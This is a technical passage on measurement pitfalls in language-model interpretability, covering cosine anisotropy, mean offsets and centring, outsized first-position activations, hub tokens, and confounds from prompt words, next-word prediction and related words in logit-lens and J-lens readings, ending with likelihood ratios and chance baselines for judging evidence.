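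$$\hat e_w \approx 0.95\,m + 0.31\,p_w$$

where $p_w$ is a vector of length one, perpendicular to $m$, that contains whatever distinguishes word $w$ from other words. The cosine between two words is

$$\hat e_w\cdot\hat e_x \approx 0.95^2 + 0.31^2\,(p_w\cdot p_x) \approx 0.90 + 0.10\,(p_w\cdot p_x)$$

For unrelated words, the last product is close to zero, so their cosine is about 0.90. The cosines for all pairs of words fall in the narrow range from 0.80 to 1.00. Subtracting the average vector removes the first term, and the typical cosine falls to about zero.

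The same relation gives a quick way to compute the average cosine over all pairs in any set of vectors. Once the vectors are scaled to length one, the squared length of their average equals this value, apart from a tiny correction for comparing each vector with itself. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) used this shortcut to avoid computing every pair.

Dot products have a different problem. Adding the same vector to every word's embedding can't change which word has the highest dot product with a given activation, so a shared mean might seem harmless here. But it does harm when the vector under study contains the mean too, as when we compare one embedding with all the others. Write each embedding as $e_w = c + r_w$, with $c$ for the average:

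$$e_x\cdot e_w = e_x\cdot c \;+\; c\cdot r_w \;+\; r_x\cdot r_w$$

The first term is the same for every word $w$. The second depends on $w$ but not on the input $x$, and when $c$ is long it outweighs the third. The highest score then always goes to the word that extends furthest along $c$, which is also the word with the longest vector. Here is an invented vocabulary whose average is (10, 0):

| Word | Vector | Dot product with "cat" | Dot product with "dog" | Centred vector | Centred, with "cat" | Centred, with "dog" |
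|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (12, 0) | 108 | 108 | (2, 0) | -2 | -2 |
| cat | (9, 3) | 90 | 72 | (-1, 3) | 10 | -8 |
| dog | (9, -3) | 72 | 90 | (-1, -3) | -8 | 10 |

"The" is the best match for every word until we centre the vectors, after which each word best matches itself. Both patterns occur in real models. If we multiply GPT-2's embeddings by its own embedding matrix, the best match for nearly every token is the token itself, while in GPT-Neo the best match for every token is the one with the longest vector.

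Centring only the list of words would leave "the" in first place, because that subtracts the same number from each score in a column. The vector under study has to lose its average as well. For an activation, this is the average activation $\bar h$ at the same layer:

$$u_w\cdot h = u_w\cdot\bar h + u_w\cdot(h-\bar h)$$

The first term adds the same amount to the score of word $w$ for every prompt. Words for which this amount is large stay at the top of the logit lens in every text, which may be part of the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in a larger GPT-Neo model. Subtracting $\bar h$ removes the term, so the lens shows what is specific to this prompt. But the model includes this term when it scores words, so without it the lens no longer shows what the model would write, and at the last layer it no longer matches the model's prediction.

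It's unclear why some models learn such an offset and others don't. One suggestion is that it helps a model control the scale of its normalization. A model's family doesn't reliably predict whether it will learn an offset. For each model, Guha reports the average cosine between embeddings plus two standard deviations, which is 0.42 for Google's Gemma 3 270M, 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, and 0.999 for the older Gemma 7B.

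### Anisotropy from layer to layer

Activations also tend to point in similar directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) took random words from different sentences and computed the average cosine similarity between their activations at every layer of GPT-2, BERT and the older model ELMo. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 at layer 12. It also tended to be higher in the later layers of BERT and ELMo.

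Ethayarajh pointed out that a raw cosine score can be badly misleading. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, then a word whose activations in different sentences have a cosine of 0.95 is less similar to itself than unrelated words are to each other, even though 0.95 on its own suggests that context hardly affects the word's activations. Ethayarajh proposed subtracting the average for random words, separately at each layer.

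However, subtracting this baseline lowers the highest possible score as the baseline rises. A perfect match scores 0.4 with a baseline of 0.6, but only 0.01 with a baseline of 0.99. The baseline in GPT-2's last layer is so high that the adjusted similarity between uses of the same word has to be close to zero, whatever the activations contain. Ethayarajh found a value close to zero there and concluded that these activations were almost as specific to their context as possible, but the value doesn't support that conclusion. Dividing the adjusted score by the highest possible one, as in $(s-b)/(1-b)$ for a score $s$ and baseline $b$, makes layers more comparable. If all vectors share one offset of equal relative size, as in the GPT-Neo example, this gives the same cosine as centring.

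Newer models vary much more. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found an average of about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B, with little change across layers. Machina and Mercer also found high values in the middle layers of Pythia 6.9B, but the values dropped sharply at the end, to 0.14 after the final normalization. In the two smallest Pythia models, the values were low in the middle layers and jumped at the end. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, report high values at every layer of three models trained on code.

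| Model | Vectors compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layers 2 to 8 | Single positions | About 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Single positions | About 0.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Single positions | About 0.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B, after the final normalization | Single positions | 0.14 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Averages over whole texts | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Averages over whole texts | 0.84 to 0.95 |

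The last two rows aren't comparable with the others, because averaging over many tokens itself raises the cosine. Averaging keeps the part that the activations share and partly cancels the parts that differ from token to token. Suppose single activations have an average cosine of 0.2 and are otherwise unrelated. Averages over 100 tokens would then have a cosine of $0.2/(0.2+0.8/100) \approx 0.96$. Tokens in one text do have content in common, so the real effect is smaller, but we can still infer little about single activations from a figure for averaged ones.

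The effect also depends on the length of the text. Solutions to the same programming problems averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. At some layers of Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between a programming language's average code length and its similarity to English descriptions reached 0.96 in absolute value. Diera and colleagues therefore compared only texts of 200 to 800 characters. Studies that average activations over a passage before comparing them with a word should match passage lengths in the same way.

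A model can perform well even when its average similarity is high. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* and found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers they focused on. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the two families that were best at transferring a skill from English to other languages, were among those at 0.99.

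An offset does not always spoil a comparison. One of the study's measures takes the five nearest neighbours of each activation and scores how well languages mix among them, from 0 to 1. Centring changed this score by an average of only 0.003. An offset can push every cosine close to 1 while leaving the order of the neighbours almost unchanged, so comparing the rankings before and after centring quickly shows whether the offset matters.

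The baseline for similarity should be measured in the model itself, because a theoretical baseline assumes that vectors spread evenly over all dimensions. In Llama, a layer's updates lie mostly within 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions, so *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured its baseline on unrelated tokens.

### A few entries that dominate the cosine

The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per dimension, so a single dimension with far larger values than the rest can account for most of the result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed the average contribution of each dimension in four models. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions produced 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension produced more than 99%.

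An entry with a large but constant value raises every cosine, but the other entries still determine which pairs look more similar. An entry that varies a lot is a bigger problem because it can determine this itself. To detect this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant entries and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In GPT-2's embeddings, the cosines without the top three entries explained over 99% of the variation in the originals. In the last layer they explained only 23%, so most of the variation in the original cosines there depended on the three removed entries.

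Setting the dominant entries to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions. In all four models, these entries reacted strongly to full stops or to the first position in the passage.

Centring removes the constant part of a large entry but not its variation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared remedies by checking how well the cosines between words agreed with human similarity ratings for about 4,600 word pairs. Centring helped in most layers but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. *Standardizing*, which also divides each entry by its standard deviation, worked best. Replacing each entry with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing did. It also needs no sample of other activations.

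Another remedy is to remove the directions along which the activations vary most. How well this worked depended on how many directions were removed. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, removing one direction worked better than removing the recommended seven. In GPT-2's last layer, removing directions didn't help much, regardless of the number.

These tests compared activations with other activations. Standardizing is riskier when the reference is an output embedding, because the model never divides by these standard deviations. If standardizing shrinks entry 5 of the activation by a factor of 100 but leaves entry 5 of the word vectors unchanged, the dot products no longer reflect the model's scoring. The logit lens doesn't need this correction, because a large entry affects its ranking only to the extent that the words' output embeddings differ in that entry. Standardizing makes more sense with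 reference vectors from whole sentences, where Krojer and colleagues used it to make LatentLens work in three models. Even then, it gives every entry the same weight, including those that are mostly noise.

It's also a mistake to keep only the directions with the most variation, a common first step in simplifying data. In the middle layers of Qwen3, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which of ten languages an activation came from. The classifiers did no better than chance using only those two directions, but were right 96 to 99% of the time using only the remaining directions, which this kind of simplification would discard.

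### Very large activations at the first position

The most extreme case is in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), which averaged activations over the tokens of a word and found cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. The first token position caused this, and the study excluded it in its three decoder models, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B.

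In Llama 3.1 8B, a passage's first activation can be as much as 310 times as long as an ordinary one. If two passages have the same first activation at this extreme, adding an unrelated vector of ordinary length to each gives sums with a cosine of about 0.99999. Adding ten ordinary tokens to each still gives a cosine of more than 0.999.

Unlike activations at other positions, the activation at the first position depends only on its own token, because a language model of this kind can't use later tokens. If every prompt starts with the same special marker, that activation is therefore identical every time. Many attention heads also give this position most of their attention, whatever the text is about. GPT-2 was trained without a starting marker, but Timkey and van Schijndel still found average cosines above 0.99 between first positions in layers 2 to 11, compared with 0.62 between other positions.

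When a few entries of an activation are huge, comparing it with word embeddings distorts the ranking of words more than it raises their similarity scores. Those entries account for nearly all of the activation's length, so the best match is whichever word has suitable values in them. The same words will then rank highest for every prompt.

Leaving out the first position solves most of this, but it should also be left out of the average used for centring. In passages of 128 tokens, a first activation of length 310 contributes a vector of length $310/128 \approx 2.4$ to the average. Subtracting that average gives every ordinary activation the same new component. If the ordinary activations had length 1 and were unrelated before, this component would be more than twice as long as they are, and centring would raise their cosines from about 0 to about 0.85 instead of lowering them.

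This leaves a word at the start of the prompt without a usable activation. Putting neutral text before the word avoids the problem, though the added text then becomes part of the context. Plotting the length of the activation at every position is also useful, because large values sometimes occur elsewhere.

Measures that compare whole sets of activations have a similar problem. Cárdenas Piepereit used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. In the middle layers, trained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 scored about 0.01, while untrained versions scored about 0.8. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activation values in the trained models. A measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours ranked the pairs more plausibly, scoring the trained models 0.18 to 0.30 and the untrained ones about 0.05.

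### Words that are close to everything

Some words are among the best matches for many unrelated vectors. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, call them *hubs*. With Euclidean distance, hubs arise because unrelated points in many dimensions are about equally far apart. If we draw random points from a normal distribution in 300 dimensions, most pairs are about 25 units apart and practically none are closer than 20. A point slightly nearer to the centre then becomes the nearest neighbour of many points without being close to any of them.

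A mean shared by all the vectors also raises their cosine similarity. In GPT-Neo, the cosine between two unrelated words is about the product of each word's cosine with the mean. For any input unrelated to both words, a word whose cosine with the mean is 0.98 will therefore score higher than one whose cosine is 0.95.

But hubs aren't always an error. Nielsen and colleagues gave five models 50,000 short contexts from each of three collections of text and listed each model's ten most likely next tokens for each context. Every model had at least one token that appeared on more than 10,000 lists. The biggest hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks, which are sensible predictions in most texts. On one collection, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't. The hubs also changed with the kind of text. For that same collection,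 the number of Pythia's lists a token appeared on had a correlation of 0.71 with the token's frequency in the collection, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books.

When "the" ranks first in the logit lens, it may correctly reflect the model's prediction, but a token that has high cosine similarity to everything is more likely to be a nuisance hub. Nielsen and colleagues found nuisance hubs when they compared activations with each other or output embeddings with each other, and they recommend a correction for such comparisons.

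A simple way to find hubs is to run the comparison on a few thousand unrelated activations and count how often each word is in the top ten. Subtracting each word's average score over those activations from its score for the activation under study corrects for hubs. With dot products, this is the same as centring the activation, because a word's average score is its dot product with the average activation. It therefore has the same drawback, which is that it lowers the score of "the" even where the model is about to write it.

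Deleting the suspicious words from the results is a cruder method. McCormick notes that the filter used on GPT-2 probably also hid some real matches when attention heads reproduced very common input words.

### How word frequency shapes the vectors

Words of similar frequency tend to have similar vectors, so the nearest neighbours of a rare word are often other rare words with nothing else in common. The standard explanation is that each training step pulls the output embedding of the correct next token toward the current activation and pushes the embeddings of all other tokens away from it. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so their embeddings are mostly pushed away, all in about the same direction.

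Machina and Mercer doubt that this explanation is complete. The pushes are small when the model predicts well, and pushes from different activations can cancel. If the explanation were complete, the output embeddings should also drift together steadily during training. In Pythia 70M, after an initial drop in evenness, they became more evenly spread for roughly the first third of training and only then bunched together. The large Pythia models ended up with quite evenly spread embeddings.

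Frequency matters for centring because a vocabulary consists mostly of rare words. The plain average over the vocabulary therefore lies among the rare words, far from the words that make up most text. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, weighted each word by its frequency instead and tested both averages on a task that compares the meanings of sentences:

| Embeddings | No centring | Plain average | Weighted average |
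|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 45.2 | 52.3 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 55.9 | 58.8 |

Subtracting the plain average made both scores slightly worse. But GloVe and word2vec are older methods that give each word one fixed vector, and the embeddings inside a language model may behave differently. A drawback of the weighted average is that it lies close to very common words, so subtracting it leaves "the" with a short vector whose direction depends on small differences. Activations don't require a choice between the two averages, because an average over running text already weights each word by its frequency.

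### Which average to subtract

Word vectors and activations need separate averages, and activations need one for each layer. Choosing which texts to average the activations over is harder.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the activations contain an extra vector $d$ that represents Japan. The average contains $p\,d$. Centring subtracts this average, which leaves $(1-p)\,d$ in the activations with Japan and adds $-p\,d$ to all the others. If every prompt in the set is about Japan, centring removes $d$ completely, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent Japan. If half the prompts are about Japan, half of $d$ remains in their activations, and the other activations seem to represent the opposite of Japan.

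Centring subtracts the overall average, which makes the averages of two equal-sized groups point in exactly opposite directions. If half the prompts are about Japan and half about Mexico, the two centred averages have a cosine of -1, however similar they were before. With $k$ groups of equal size whose centred averages have equal lengths, the average cosine between groups is $-1/(k-1)$. Diera and colleagues compared 11 programming languages after subtracting the average over all of them, so the neutral value would be about -0.1. A slightly negative score between two languages therefore doesn't mean that the model treats them as opposites.

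*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) argues that activations form separate clusters and spread fairly evenly within them. Subtracting a single average from all activations would then leave the gap between clusters in place. In GPT-2 small, activations fall into two clusters, and centring each one separately brings the average cosine close to zero at every layer. But this also deletes whatever distinguishes the clusters, which could be what the researcher wanted to measure if the clusters were languages or topics.

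For the Tokyo prompt, a reasonable average would come from several thousand positions of ordinary text at the same layer, excluding the first position of each text. Applying the lens to this average shows what subtracting it would remove. If "Japan" ranks high, the sample contains too much text about Japan. If the top tokens are "the" and a comma, centring will mostly remove the model's general tendency to produce common words.

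## High similarity caused by words in the prompt, the next word or related words

If "Japan" still ranks first after a researcher has centred the vectors, left out the first position and checked for hubs, the activation does resemble the vector for "Japan". But this may only be because the word is in the prompt, the model is about to write it, or the prompt contains a similar word such as "Tokyo". None of these would show that the model worked out the country for itself. Changing the prompt is usually the best way to tell which explanation is right, since each predicts a different change in the score.

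### The word at the current position

In the prompt "Last year she flew to Japan", the activation at "Japan" is likely to match the word's input embedding because the activation is a sum that still includes that embedding. To remove this effect, we can change the prompt to "Last year she flew to the country whose capital is Tokyo" and read the activation at "Tokyo". The sum no longer includes the embedding of "Japan", so a match with "Japan" must come from something the layers added or from the similarity between "Japan" and "Tokyo".

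The Jacobian lens has the same problem. In the experiment that mixed the input embeddings of two countries, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports J-lens ranks at the country's own position. When the embedding was unmixed, the country's name started to appear in the lens after only a few layers, well before the layers where the J-lens usually gives meaningful results.

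If changing the prompt isn't practical, we can split the score instead. The activation is the sum of the input embedding $e$ and everything the layers have added, $r_\ell$, so for any reference vector $v_w$

$$v_w\cdot h_\ell = v_w\cdot e + v_w\cdot r_\ell$$

If nearly all of the score comes from $v_w\cdot e$, the layers have added almost nothing that resembles the word. It's best to report both parts, because a layer that cancels the embedding makes $v_w\cdot r_\ell$ negative, which on its own could look as if the model represented the opposite of Japan.

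### Words copied from earlier in the prompt

Attention can copy a word to later positions. In "Japan won the match, and afterwards the players went", the word "Japan" could rank high at "went", although it is neither the current word nor a likely next one. Replacing "Japan" with "The home side" shows whether the score depends on the mention, but it also removes the information about which country won. "The team from Tokyo" avoids the word while keeping that information, so if "Japan" still scores high, literal copying can't explain it.

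Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that seem to specialize in this kind of copying. They selected the 1% of heads in the middle layers that passed on J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, then switched them off. At the most affected layers, 67% of the J-lens's top 25 words remained in the top 25, compared with 86% after switching off the same number of random heads. The model's top next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. So a fair amount of what the lens returns depends on information from other positions, and much of that information has little effect on the next word. These results don't measure how much the lens repeats the prompt, because the same heads also copy concepts that the model worked out itself.

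Another experiment in the paper comes closer to such a measure. The model read lists of 80 unrelated words, and at each comma the researchers counted how many of the words read so far were among the J-lens's top 25. When they counted words that appeared at any of the middle layers, they found about six at a time. At a single layer, they found only one or two. The count didn't grow as the list went on, because older words dropped out. An unrelated word from much earlier in the text is therefore less likely to be an echo than a recent one. Counting words that appear at any of the middle layers also makes echoes look several times more common than they are at a single layer.

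*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested for a similar effect with an *oracle*, a model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. The study looked for signs that a model had settled on an answer, to walk or to drive, before its written reasoning got there. Since that reasoning often contained the word "walk", the oracle might simply have picked the word up from the text. The study therefore sorted 110 readings, each from a span of five tokens, by whether the word occurred in or near the span:

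| Where the words occurred | Readings that said "walk" |
|---|---|
| "Walk" in the span itself | 2 of 8 |
| No "walk" in the span | 64 of 102 |
| Only "walk", not "drive", within 25 tokens | 12 of 13 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the oracle wasn't just reading the word from the span, though eight cases is very few. But the last row suggests that nearby text had a strong influence, so *Committed Before Reasoning* treats single readings from such passages as uninterpretable. The readings also came in groups of five from the same piece of reasoning, so there are far fewer than 110 independent pieces of evidence.

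A neater solution is to mention all the alternatives in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a history of choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Both versions of the prompt therefore mentioned repeating and switching. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens returned words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Copying alone wouldn't explain this difference, and neither would the next word, which was "A" or "B".

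### How a mere mention primes a word

The same paper tested whether a model can hold a concept in mind on request. The model had to concentrate on a topic, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the ...". The researchers then applied the J-lens to the copied words. At "ook", a piece of "crookedly", the top word at several layers was "orange".

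The experiment covered many trials and several Claude models. A trial counted as a hit if the target ranked first at any layer and any position in the copied text. The hit rate was close to zero without any instruction, but telling the model to concentrate on the target produced hits in a substantial share of trials. Neither the copied sentence nor a general tendency of the lens to return these words can therefore explain the hits. On their own, these results suggest that the instruction to concentrate caused them.

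An appendix adds a condition in which the prompt mentions the target without asking the model to do anything with it. In the tasks with categories and arithmetic expressions, the mention alone produced a hit in most trials, and instructing the model to concentrate on the target raised the rate only slightly. Forbidding the model to think about the target gave about the same rate as mentioning it. But telling the model that the target was irrelevant to the task reduced the rate well below that of a plain mention in every model.

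So most of the apparent effect of the instruction was priming by mention. The rate was lower for "irrelevant" targets, which were also in the prompt, so a word's presence in the prompt doesn't fully determine the rate. The difference between mentioning and concentrating may also be larger than the rates suggest, because a trial counts if it has one hit anywhere in the sentence. If a mention already produces a hit in most trials, concentrating can't raise the rate much further. Counting the positions with a hit in each trial would be more informative.

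The results also depended on how the researchers phrased the instruction. In a third task, where Opus 4.5 had to keep track of the number of characters in a line, the share of top-ranked numbers that were correct varied from 14% to 56% across phrasings. A comparison based on a single phrasing could easily be misleading.

A further experiment shows that a conclusion drawn from a primed word could be badly wrong. The model read an instruction to imagine that the code was written in Python, followed by a piece of JavaScript. In this and three similar tasks, the J-lens score for the name of the imagined property rose by several standard deviations. A probe was also trained to recognise the real property from the part of the activation outside the J-lens vectors. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, whereas text that really had the property changed it by three to six standard deviations.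 A high score for "Python" at those positions therefore reflects the instruction and is only weak evidence of how the model represents the code.

Mentioning a word also affects what models report about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added a concept's vector to the activations of two large open models, then asked whether the models noticed an injected thought and what it was about. In some runs, they also changed the model's earlier reply to the concept's name, for example from "Ok." to "Bread." For injections at layer 35 of Qwen3-235B, the mention raised the rate of correct answers from 6.1% to 23.8%. Without an injection, the mention never led either model to report a thought, so the mention and the injected vector seem to have reinforced each other. If lens scores behave in the same way, subtracting the score measured on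 a prompt that only mentions the word would not remove the whole effect of the mention.

### Words the model is about to write

A high score for "Tokyo" at the end of "The capital of Japan is" shows little beyond what the model will write next. We can change the prompt to "The number of letters in the name of Japan's capital is", so that the next word should be "five". "Tokyo" is now neither in the prompt nor the answer, but the model may still have to work it out to count the letters. Asking for the first letter would be worse, because the answer "T" might raise the scores of words that begin with T.

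Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens returned "Soccer" just before the model wrote it. Across 14 categories, the order of the candidates in the lens was closely related to their order in the next-word prediction, especially in later layers. The researchers say some relationship of this kind is inevitable because of how they constructed the lens. The citrus example is better evidence that the model represents a concept, because the next token after "ook" is "edly", which is unrelated to citrus.

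With the J-lens, ruling out the next word isn't enough, because the lens also covers words the model may write much later. For example, a model that answers "five" might go on to explain that Tokyo is the capital. It makes sense to sample several longer continuations and leave out prompts where the target often appears in them.

Another option is to ignore any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Gurnee and colleagues used this rule when they removed J-lens content from activations, to avoid deleting words the model was about to write. The rule would remove the most obvious predictions from a list of top words. But it would also hide an intermediate concept that happened to be a plausible next word, and it wouldn't remove words that come later.

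Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, tried to remove next-word prediction from the lens itself. Since the next-word prediction comes from an activation's own position, they built one J-lens that excludes same-position effects and another that includes only those effects. They tested both on Qwen3-8B, using six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts.

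To measure next-word prediction, they counted how many layers in a row, going back from the last one, had the text's actual next token as the top word. To measure concept recall, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate concept was in the top ten:

| Effects included in the lens | Next-word prediction (layers) | Concept recall (combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
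| Only later positions | 0.63 | 15.02 |
| Only the same position | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |

Leaving out same-position effects reduced next-word prediction by a third and concept recall by a fifth. A lens built only from same-position effects recovered about 91% as many concepts as the full lens. The two kinds of content evidently overlap, and the researchers concluded that the link between them is closer than they had expected.

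However, the averages hide large differences between tasks. On multi-step facts, leaving out same-position effects lowered next-word prediction from 1.65 to 1.15 layers and left concept recall almost unchanged (16.58 to 16.75). In arithmetic with several operations, recall fell by half. So the method may work for prompts like the one about Tokyo. But recall was counted without control words, so some hits could occur only because the concept is related to something in the prompt.

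Yan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the J-lens might include predictions. Let $y$ be the average of the final activations at the current and later positions. If the activations $h$ follow a normal distribution, and under mild conditions on the later layers, the average Jacobian is exactly the matrix that a least-squares regression would find for predicting $y$ from $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

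In the earlier example with "spider" and "eight", the regression slope was one half but the average Jacobian was zero because the activations contained either 0 or 2 units of "spider", which is far from a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the amounts are normally distributed around the threshold of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is steep but smooth. A few activations then lie on the threshold, where a small change has a large effect, and they raise the average Jacobian to about 0.4, the same as the regression slope.

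How well the J-lens leaves out predictions therefore depends partly on how the model's activations are distributed. Real activations aren't normally distributed, but in Qwen3-8B the difference between the two matrices shrank toward the last layer. The J-lens may not leave out predictions equally well at every layer or in every model.

### Words related to the prompt or the answer

In the prompt about the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, "Japan" is related to both "Tokyo" and "yen", and related words often have similar vectors. A trace of "Tokyo" in the activation could therefore alone give "Japan" a high score.

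We can estimate how much. Let $a$ be the cosine between the activation and "Tokyo", and $c$ the cosine between the vectors for "Tokyo" and "Japan". If the activation resembles "Japan" only through "Tokyo", the cosine between the activation and "Japan" will be $ac$. If the actual cosine is $s$, then

$$s_{\text{rest}} = \frac{s - ac}{\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

is the cosine that remains after removing the "Tokyo" direction from both vectors. With invented values of $a = 0.4$ and $c = 0.5$, "Tokyo" alone would give "Japan" a score of 0.20. If the observed score is 0.35, the remaining cosine is about 0.19. This correction can go too far, because part of what "Tokyo" and "Japan" have in common may be exactly what the model uses to represent the country. It also has to include every related word in the prompt and the likely answer, not just "Tokyo".

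In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens returned "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" after the model had read only the word "shark" from a list, though almost none of these words were in the list. When all 80 words in a list came from one category, nearly all of them were in the lens's top 25 at some middle layer after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. When the list moved to a new category, the old words disappeared within a few items. The researchers suggest that the model represents the shared category, which the lens can express only through words in that category.

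Related numbers can also score high together. After a line of 40 characters, the J-lens returned "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". The same can happen with translations and spelling variants, which complicates the claim that multilingual models think in English.

Control words therefore need to be as closely related to the prompt as the target is. Almost any country related to the topic would score higher than "Wednesday" in the Tokyo prompt. For the prompt about the letters in the capital's name, "Osaka" and "Kyoto" are good controls for "Tokyo" because they are also five-letter Japanese cities. If all three score about the same, the scores probably reflect the topic rather than the capital.

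It's harder to find a control for "Japan" in the currency prompt, because few words are as close to both "Tokyo" and "yen". Any useful intermediate concept will be related to both the clue and the answer. Choosing a target that is in neither the prompt nor the answer rules out direct copying and next-word prediction as causes of the similarity, but the target will still be related to both. Because the embeddings of related words overlap, an intervention that replaces "France" could also partly replace "Paris".

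A better solution is to keep the related words and change only which one matters. Take the prompt "He left Cairo for Tokyo. The number of letters in the name of the country he is now in is". The relevant country is Japan, so the answer is "five". If we replace "he is now in" with "he left", the relevant country becomes Egypt, but the answer is still "five". Both cities keep their positions in the prompt, so copying, topic and next word can't easily explain why "Japan" would score higher in the first version and "Egypt" in the second. The test needs a model that gets both answers right for many such pairs of countries, because it might guess "five" without identifying either country.

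## How much a score counts as evidence: chance levels and control comparisons

Even in the test with Cairo and Tokyo, "Japan" could score higher in the right version by luck. A score supports a claim only as far as that score is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

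The odds of the claim after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is 1, the odds don't change, however striking the result looks.

Take the claim that an activation in the currency prompt represents Japan, and suppose we give it a probability of 20% in advance. All the numbers here are illustrative:

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
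|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan" is in the top ten | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 27% |
| "Japan" beats 19 equally related countries | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 78% |

Finding "Japan" in the top ten is weak evidence because "Tokyo" and "yen" would often put it there even if the claim were false. The second result is harder to get even if the claim is true, but it is much better evidence because it would rarely happen if the claim were false.

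*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives a similar example from attempts to reconstruct what a person is looking at from brain activity. Suppose a reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time if it reflects the brain signal and 90% of the time if it doesn't, because the image generator makes realistic pictures either way. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06. If the test is instead to use the same reconstruction to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates, and this succeeds 90% of the time if it reflects the brain signal and 1% of the time if it doesn't, the ratio is 90.

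A list of plausible words from a lens has the same weakness as a realistic picture. Having a language model turn the list into a fluent summary doesn't fix this, because a summary made only from the list can't contain more information about the activation than the list does.

### What chance alone produces

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 with a word chosen in advance would be more than three standard deviations above zero.

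The top word in a ranked list has a higher chance level because it's the best match in the whole vocabulary. Among 128,000 random vectors, the best match typically has a cosine of about 0.07, which is about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. The formula $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$, where $n$ is the number of vectors, gives a quick but slightly high estimate (0.076 here).

Real vectors don't spread evenly over all dimensions. To see how much this matters, we can measure the standard deviation $s$ of the cosines between unrelated activations and words, after centring, and compute an effective number of dimensions, $1/s^2$. If $s$ is 0.1, the vectors behave roughly as if they had only 100 dimensions, and the best of 128,000 random matches is near 0.4. Searching 32 layers and 20 positions as well multiplies the number of comparisons by 640:

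| Effective dimensions | Spread of random cosines | Typical best match at one layer and position | Typical best match over 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The last column is an upper limit because it treats the 640 activations as independent, although those from neighbouring layers resemble each other. But the rows differ enough that a cosine of 0.3 could be overwhelming evidence against chance in one model and no evidence in another.

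For ranks, the calculation is simpler. If a word has a probability $\gamma$ of reaching the top ten at one place by chance, its probability of doing so at least once in $m$ independent places is

$$1-(1-\gamma)^m$$

For a random word in a vocabulary of 128,000, $\gamma$ is 0.008%, and checking 640 places raises the chance of at least one hit to only about 5%. But "Japan" is related to a prompt about Tokyo. If that relation gives it a 2% chance at each place, the chance of at least one hit is 33% across 20 independent places, and a hit becomes more likely than not at about 35.

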